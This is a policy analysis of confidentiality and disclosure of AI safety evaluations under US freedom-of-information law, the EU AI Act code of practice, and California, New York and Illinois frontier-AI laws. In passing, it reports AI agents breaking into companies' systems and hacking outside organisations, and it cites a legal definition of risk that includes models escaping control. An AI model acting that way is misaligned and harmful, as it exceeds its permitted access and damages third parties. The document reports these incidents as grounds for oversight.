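Government bodies, unlike METR, have to answer requests under freedom-of-information law. Anyone could ask CAISI for its 40 or more evaluations, but the law's exemptions cover most of what a requester would want.

Suppose a journalist asks CAISI for its full file on an unreleased model. The file contains technical details from the developer, the institute's own scores, a draft memo on what to tell the White House, and a section on nuclear weapons.

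- *The developer's details.* The American Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A testing agreement can contain exactly that promise.
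- *The scores.* CAISSI produced these itself, so the commercial exemption fits less well. It could still apply if the scores would reveal something confidential that the company had supplied.
- *The draft memo.* Another exemption protects advice and opinions that officials exchange before a decision. It generally does not protect bare facts.
- *The nuclear section.* CAISSI could withhold anything properly classified, and a separate law on nuclear secrets would support it.

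The journalist has a better chance of getting the scores than anything else, but it might take an appeal or a lawsuit, and the model might be obsolete by then. CAISI can't simply choose to release the rest, because American officials who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime.

British law produces similar results through different rules. UK AISI can refuse to release information that a company gave it in confidence. It can also refuse if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, but must first weigh the harm against the public interest. Information that comes from GCHQ, or relates to it, is exempt without any such weighing. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, helped review Zero Energy, so this exemption could cover some of the paperwork behind even the institute's most open report.

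Each of these exemptions is reasonable on its own, but together they leave readers dependent on what the institute chooses to publish and what the developer has agreed to let it publish. It therefore matters a great deal whether the institute is free to publish unfavorable findings.

### Who CAISSI answers to

The administration hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The director of NIST has been the centre's acting head since then.

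In the same months the White House took a larger part in testing. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems a few weeks earlier. The White House was also working with developers on safety measures that it did not disclose, and lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc", according to Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so Americans knew neither the rules of the tests nor the results.

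On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration would move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' summary of the report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said the move was needed because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its decisions on AI.

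The Associated Press followed on 8 November with a story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the news agency that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had started asking why.

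Critics quoted in the story feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in the public's interest. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and OpenAI and others have asked for it to get more.

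The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that President Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership in the technology. It did not deny the new reporting line or explain why publication had stopped.

The evidence for interference is thin. It comes from two anonymous former officials, although The Information's earlier report points the same way, and no source in either story says that anyone changed a test result. CAISI was also never as independent as a court or a central bank. It worked for the commerce secretary, who had already made it the industry's main point of contact in government, so it was supposed to both help companies and find fault with their models. Britain has a milder version of this problem, since its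 government tests Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models and has also signed memorandums with those companies about investment and public services.

The American case is more worrying because it combines political control with silence about its testing. If a White House office pressed UK AISI's American counterpart to soften a finding, outsiders would have no earlier version or published method to check it against. They might not know that the evaluation had taken place. An informal reporting line makes this worse because it leaves fewer records of who asked for what.

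The Federation of American Scientists warned against relying entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence" in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a set of proposals for strengthening a presidential order on AI. CAISI could partly meet that objection without revealing any secrets by publishing a list of the released models it has tested, with dates, the subjects of the tests and whether the safeguards were on. The administration has instead turned to the companies, which are to hire outside auditors under a voluntary September accord.

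## Confidential model reports under the European Union's code of practice

CAISI and UK AISI see only what companies agree to show them, but the European Commission's AI Office can legally demand information and fine companies that refuse. Under a voluntary code, companies have also promised to send the office a full safety report, with almost no redactions, on each of the most capable models they sell in Europe, while the public gets at most a summary.

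### The law and the code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from very advanced abilities. These duties currently apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2025) lists four duties under Article 55: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure.

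The Act leaves open how a company should do these things. On 10 July 2025 the Commission released a code of practice that turns the duties into specific steps. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or by other means. According to CSET, signing gives a company a "presumption of conformity", so regulators will assume that a company that follows the code also obeys the law. According to the code's opening text, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

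The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with systemic risk. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies outside the code must demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as Google but has not promised to file the same report.

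### What the AI Office receives

The code calls this report a Safety and Security Model Report. Companies also publish their own "model reports", so "EU model report" is a clearer term for the one that goes to the AI Office. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the rules for it in full on an unofficial website.

The company must justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. It also describes its safeguards, its security, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. For its evaluations, it must supply:

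- all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks
- the tasks, the way it ran and scored them, and its elicitation methods
- comparisons with human scores (where applicable), between versions of the model and between test settings
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
- the access and other resources that internal and outside testers had

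The code's reporting requirements overlap heavily with STREAM's, but they cover cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation as well as weapons. The random samples are an improvement on STREAM, which lets a company choose which question to show. In the invented extract, where the model refused 30 of 150 questions, five random transcripts would include at least one refusal about two times in three, and 20 would include one about 99% of the time. But the company draws the sample itself, so the AI Office has to trust that it is random.

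The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it puts the model on the market, but does not have to wait for approval. It can take up to 15 business days longer if it immediately files an interim report and the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report includes the company's reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but need not include the test results. The Office might therefore not see those results until three weeks after the model goes on sale.

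The deadline also depends on a release, so an EU model report never comes due for a model that a company uses only internally. METR's four-company assessment, however, was largely about the danger from internal models.

After release, the company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident. If it changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also give the AI Office an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with an earlier model. The Office should receive each update within five business days of the company signing off on it.

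### Gaps in the full version

Companies may redact an EU model report only where national security laws that apply to them require it. They cannot redact it to protect commercial secrets, which is the reason Anthropic gave for most of its redactions in the Opus 4.6 report.

The national security exception probably covers some results of the US government's nuclear tests on Claude. Companies can test for nuclear risks using harmless substitutes for classified questions, and could report those results. But the AI Office may know little more than the public does about the nuclear risks that models pose.

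An unredacted report can also be incomplete. The company includes outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, and small companies may give less detail. METR's reviews showed that a company can leave a relevant fact out of even its full report. As a partial remedy, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years and give them to the AI Office on request.

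### The public summary

Companies have to publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove material that would make safety or security measures less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must still describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards and security measures.

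| | Report to the AI Office | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| When it is due | On release, or up to 15 business days later | No deadline, and only if the condition applies |
| Test results | All that are relevant to systemic risk | A high-level description of the risk assessment's results |
| Test conditions | Methods, scoring, elicitation and random samples | No specific requirement |
| Permitted removals | Only those that national security law requires | Details that would weaken safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information |

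The company need not publish a summary if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no other reason to think it materially riskier. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment, with its own report filed. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model could easily qualify, but a company's new, most capable model should not.

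For a flagship model, publication depends on whether it is "necessary". The code does not say who decides this, so in practice the company decides first. It could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that publication would add nothing to the assessment of risk. An outside scientist could reply that nobody knows whether publication would help until other experts have read the report. CSET criticises the condition for significantly reducing public scrutiny of companies' safety practices.

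It is unclear whether any company has published a summary specifically to meet this rule. In July 2026, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). An ordinary public model report could also serve as the summary, since it usually gives high-level results and describes safeguards. But unless the company labels it as the summary, readers cannot tell how it relates to the confidential report held in Brussels.

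### Independent evaluators

Under the code, outside evaluators test the model for systemic risks before release, alongside the company's own staff. They must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company, and free to reach their own conclusions. The company must give them adequate time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's chain of thought and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

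A company can skip outside testing if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a reasonable search. The company must then explain the lack of outside testing in the EU model report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable because the field has few qualified evaluators, but a company could also fail to appoint any because it offered unattractive terms.

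After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version, that version's chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It promises not to retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and it cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

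Those publication terms are better than the ones METR accepted for its early reviews of Anthropic, when the company could veto publication. But METR read Anthropic's unredacted risk reports, while the code gives evaluators no right to read the EU model report. Evaluators can therefore find out whether a model is dangerous, but they can't tell whether the company described its own tests honestly.

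### Objections from industry and its critics

Companies had wanted looser rules. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models, which it described as far beyond normal practice. It recommended letting companies rely on bug bounties, responsible disclosure and external research after release instead. It also warned that six-monthly reports on whether companies were following their safety frameworks would take engineers away from safety work, and that detailed technical documentation could expose trade secrets and hazardous information.

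The drafters made some concessions. The final code requires "adequate" access instead, lets companies set the selection criteria and security measures, and requires a review of the safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if something has gone wrong. The drafters kept the six-monthly updates for the most capable models, with the three exceptions, and kept access to versions with few safeguards. A bug bounty on the public product is a poor substitute for that access.

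These changes did not satisfy Meta, which claimed the code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Google signed but also expressed concern about innovation.

The need to protect trade secrets is a stronger argument against publishing information than against reporting it to a regulator. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential, particularly where it includes trade secrets or other confidential business information, and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. A journalist who asked the Commission for an EU model report would probably have no more success than one who asked CAISSI for a test file. EU law on access to documents lets the Commission refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest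 in disclosure.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists the Office's main powers by article of the Act. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of annual global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

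The Office has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began.

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Office wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. She would not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler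 leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

On 11 September, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. But the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

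Virkkunen gave more detail in October, saying that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation into agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had first judged the two companies' volunteered documents insufficient. Those documents were not necessarily EU model reports, but the episode shows that the Office does not simply accept what companies give it.

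There is no sign so far of a fine, a recall or a published evaluation under the new powers. The reach of these powers is also uncertain. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's view that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is built around products that companies put on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed to another limit, which is that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and is now using a different one.

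### What readers can learn from a report they cannot see

A company that submits a model report to the EU's AI Office has to commit itself to specific claims before a body that can investigate and fine it. This should make the company more careful. The Office's receipt of the report does not mean that it agrees with the claims, or even that anyone there has studied them.

The Office's silence about a report may be only weak evidence that the report is not misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that one report in five is seriously misleading, and that the Office publicly objects to half of the misleading reports it reads closely. If it reads every report closely, the chance that a report it has not publicly objected to is misleading falls from 20% to 11%. If it reads only a quarter of them closely, the chance falls only to 18%.

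A reader who gets a summary may not see what is missing, because the code does not require companies to mark their removals. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report and would notice if the company had published the extract's 38% and left out the 62%, but the code does not require it to tell anyone. The Office can also check whether the company ran its tests as described, by asking for more samples or testing the model itself, and can judge whether the results support the conclusion. Readers will learn what the Office finds only if it speaks or acts publicly.

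Article 78 allows the Office to disclose some information. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The spokesperson revealed no trade secrets, and the public learned something that OpenAI had little reason to publicize. The Office could similarly publish a list of the EU model reports it has received, with their dates and whether it has finished reviewing them.

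The code allows outsiders who do not work for the regulator only one kind of check, which is to repeat the tests. A summary would not contain enough detail for this, but evaluators with access to the model after release could design similar tests, run them on a version with few safeguards and publish their findings. How well this works depends largely on how much access companies give them, which the AI Office asked about in August.

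## Redacted safety documents under California and New York law

Under the EU code, the AI Office receives an almost unredacted report and the public gets a summary at most. California's law, by contrast, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish their safety documents. They may black out sensitive passages, and the law gives no state official a routine right to read what was removed. New York has passed nearly the same rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

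### What California makes public

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

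The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

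A large developer has to publish two documents:

- *A frontier AI framework.* This describes how the company manages catastrophic risk in general. It covers ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from models that the company uses internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.
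- *A transparency report.* This is due by the time the company releases a new or substantially modified model. It must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. An ordinary model report can serve as the transparency report.

The law lets each developer choose its tests, but the developer must then follow its own framework. It does not require most of the details in the STREAM standard, such as the number of questions or the grading method.

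### Redactions and confidential summaries

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey federal or state law. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

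In the invented extract from a model report, the note "[REDACTED: prompting method, two paragraphs]" describes the character of the missing passage. SB 53 would also require the developer to justify the redaction, but "trade secret" might be enough.

The rule would not help with the extract's missing 62%. A transparency report only has to summarize the risk assessments, and a developer that leaves a figure out of a summary has not redacted anything, so it has nothing to mark or justify.

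There seems to be no prominent example yet of a document that marks and explains redactions under SB 53. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The closest example is Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, which labels its redactions, though Anthropic did this voluntarily. The usual label, "intellectual property protection", gives a reason for the redaction but doesn't describe the kind of material removed.

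SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. This goes further than the EU code, which requires a report only when a model goes on the market.

SB 53 exempts these summaries from the California Public Records Act, so members of the public cannot get them through a records request. The California Legislature said the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The office must send the legislature and governor an anonymised, combined report on serious safety incidents each year, but this report need not cover the internal-use summaries.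 The public may therefore never find out whether a particular company sent one.

The office cannot easily check the summaries either, because it does not receive the assessments behind them. No clause in SB 53 entitles the office or the state's attorney general to the unredacted version of a published document. The attorney general could presumably demand the unredacted text in an investigation or lawsuit, and the five-year rule should ensure it still exists, but he would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

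### New York removes official access

An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gave officials more access. It required developers to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

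*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the earlier text with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The new text has the same two public documents, grounds for redaction, duty to describe and justify each redaction, and five-year retention period. It omits the earlier clause that let officials see the unredacted text.

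New York's RAISE Act creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must send the office their summaries of internal-use risk, reports of serious incidents, and a statement about their ownership and contacts. They only have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, so the office will see the same redacted versions as the public. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the office's role more broadly, as receiving developers' safety reports in place of the attorney general.

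The office could get more access by making rules. The act allows it to consider further reporting requirements and gives "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office" as an example, but doesn't specify whether developers could redact the copies they send. If the office required full copies, New York would have a small version of the EU arrangement. But the act's exemption from public records requests doesn't mention frameworks, so developers would have to rely on the state's general exemption for trade secrets and might resist sending full copies.

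In other respects New York is somewhat stricter than California. A framework must describe the company's approach "in detail", and the office must agree to any change in the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law in Illinois on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does. The audits begin in 2028.

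The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to everything it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them at the developer's premises and take no copies. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result.

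The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on safety documents, which includes the rules on redactions and false statements. An auditor could therefore conclude that a redaction was unnecessary or that a published claim did not match the full text. The auditor must also describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, which would give readers more information than most attestations do.

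The developer publishes the auditor's report and may redact it on the same grounds as its own documents. State officials also receive the redacted version. The act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" officials from records requests, although it does not entitle officials to have them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
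| Who has an express right to the unredacted documents | Nobody | Nobody, though the office may make further rules | The auditor |
| Who receives summaries of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management and homeland security agency |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
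| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the bill's last weeks, lists provisions that legislators had cut in response to opponents. These would have required independent audits starting in 2030, set the maximum penalty at $10 million, and required companies to publish their risk assessments for models used internally.

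Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, while AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by 2029 and then bars unregistered people from doing audits needed for compliance with state law. Neither law seems to require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Connecticut and Virginia already had laws on independent verification, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

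Congress could still override these state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft in June. A Senate draft followed in September. It would override state AI laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026.

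### How much a trade secret can cover

Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, published the most detailed criticism of these redaction rules two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examined bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. Hattingh accepted that developers need to protect valuable secrets, but thought the bills protected them far too generously.

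Information generally qualifies as a trade secret if its owner takes steps to keep it secret and it is commercially valuable because competitors do not have it. The best-known examples in AI are algorithms and model weights, but the definition could also cover system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to its model), research ideas, and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability could qualify. This is awkward for a transparency law, because that capability might be the danger the public needs to know about.

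Test methods could easily qualify too. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which a competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers would be unable to judge the result.

Other companies will redact information that is only arguably a trade secret. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when someone sues, so a developer can claim secrecy for an embarrassing passage and expect nobody to challenge it. Hattingh mentions earlier disputes over fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workplace diversity figures and the algorithms American courts use in sentencing.

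Most of this criticism also applies to the laws that California, New York and Illinois later enacted. None of them requires a developer to publish a trade secret, even when the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk, and none has a procedure for challenging a redaction. The justification they require for redactions is still vague. Officials have less access under the enacted laws than under the New York and Illinois bills Hattingh examined, which would have let the attorney general request the unredacted text.

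His remark that developers' redactions are in effect presumed valid needs a small qualification. All three laws permit only "necessary" redactions, and a large developer that publishes a non-compliant document can face a penalty, so an attorney general could sue over an unjustified redaction. The law firm ZwillGen warns developers to avoid excessive trade-secret redactions that would undercut their disclosures. But a lawsuit is a slow and costly way to find out what was redacted, and the attorney general would have to sue without having read the passage.

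### The pesticide and tobacco cases

Hattingh also argues that generous exemptions now could make stricter laws harder to pass later. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. American courts treat trade secrets as property, and publishing a secret destroys its value. Whether a disclosure law counts as a taking depends heavily on whether the owner had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the information would stay secret.

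The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides in order to sell them, and objected to a 1978 law that let the agency disclose some of it. The Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

- Before October 1972, the law had not promised secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and disclosure was not a taking.
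- From then until the end of September 1978, the law did promise to protect data that a company had marked as trade secrets. Disclosing that data would be a taking.
- After September 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency could disclose the data and submitted it anyway, so disclosure was not a taking.

The Court left the law in place (Hattingh writes incorrectly that it struck down part of it) and told Monsanto to seek compensation for anything the government had taken. A state might therefore be able to force an AI developer to disclose a secret by paying for it, but a leading developer's best methods could be worth more than any legislature would spend.

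A later case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), was more favourable to companies. A divided federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them if this could reduce risks to public health. The state had never promised secrecy, but as Hattingh reads the decision, the court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

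Suppose that in 2030 California required developers to publish any test method that readers need to judge a catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that it had invested in its methods while SB 53 let it redact every genuine trade secret, however important to safety. The longer the redaction rule had been in force, the more it would resemble the tradition that helped Philip Morris.

This argument might well fail. SB 53 contains no promise about documents that developers write under future laws, and Monsanto lost its claim for data submitted after the rules had changed. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court also distinguished raisins from hazardous products, such as pesticides, whose sellers must disclose safety information. California would argue that a model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon is a hazardous product too. Still, a method invented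 in 2026 could remain secret and valuable in 2030, and the threat of a long lawsuit might make legislators cautious. They could easily have removed most of the doubt by writing a limit into the law at the start.

### Two proposed remedies

Hattingh's main proposal is to bar developers from redacting a trade secret if disclosing it is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. A developer could still redact the same passage for another reason, such as public safety, and the law could state that some secrets, such as model weights, always stay exempt.

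His other proposal is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends the attorney general its redactions and a justification for each.
2. The attorney general evaluates them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to give the public the information it needs.
4. The developer publishes the revised document.

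Legislators could make the review compulsory or optional, give it to an independent body, and decide who bears the burden of proof. Similar procedures already exist under federal rules on hazardous chemicals, which let the government challenge a company's claim of secrecy and let members of the public petition for such a challenge.

In the invented extract, the attorney general might accept that the exact prompts are a trade secret but object that readers cannot interpret a 38% score without knowing how hard the testers tried. The developer could then offer to publish the number of tries, the limits on time and tokens, and a statement that it had tuned the prompts on separate questions. This would give readers most of what they needed without revealing the prompts to competitors. In its pilot review, METR similarly persuaded Anthropic to summarise evidence that the company had redacted.

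Hattingh considers the public-interest limit the more important of the two because it would also shape companies' expectations about future laws. But he concedes that without enforcement it might change few redactions. The procedure would need staff who understand AI testing, and the model could be outdated before the procedure ends. A sensible version would probably let the developer release its model first and correct the document later.

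Neither remedy would cover information that a developer left out of the full document. Hattingh points out that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include, which he gives as a reason his limit would not burden them much. This freedom is also the proposal's biggest weakness, because a developer that expected to lose an argument over a paragraph could leave it out. California would therefore also need a list of what a transparency report must contain, and STREAM would be a reasonable starting point for biological and chemical tests.

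### The case for strong protection

Developers have good reasons to want broad redaction rights. A company can later publish a passage it wrongly redacted, but it cannot undo a disclosure that the state wrongly required. A company may also invest less in new ways of testing its models if competitors can copy them for free. Staff who know they can redact the public version can also be more candid in the full one, which helps anyone entitled to read it.

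Six weeks after the signing, Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies were struggling with compliance questions such as how to protect their trade secrets. It also quoted Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who expected compliance to be fairly easy because the companies were "basically already doing these things". Anthropic, which supported SB 53, similarly said the law would formalise what it and many other developers already did.

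These arguments are persuasive against hasty publication, but much less so against review. Hattingh's procedure would give the developer a hearing before anything became public. Showing the unredacted text to an official who must keep it confidential would not destroy the secret, and companies that follow the EU code have already agreed to do that in Brussels. The remaining risk is theft or a leak, which the state could reduce by having officials read the documents on the company's premises, as Illinois allows for auditors.

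### False statements and whistleblowers

Without a review, readers of a redacted document depend mainly on the developer's fear of being caught lying. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their own frameworks. New York and Illinois have copied both rules.

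The word "misleading" is useful because a statement can mislead by omission. An attorney general could argue that the invented extract's reassuring conclusion was misleading without the 62% score from ten tries. The developer would reply that it had relied on the single-try score in good faith. The laws excuse any statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this defence to SB 53 in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The defence is fair to a company that makes an honest mistake, but it would also protect many optimistic readings of ambiguous tests.

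The penalties are also small. The $1 million maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. The EU's maximum is 3%. The rule probably still discourages outright lies, because several false statements could bring several penalties and a lawsuit would be embarrassing. But only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and he would first need to learn of the missing 62%.

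The attorney general is most likely to learn of a violation from an employee. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, and may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

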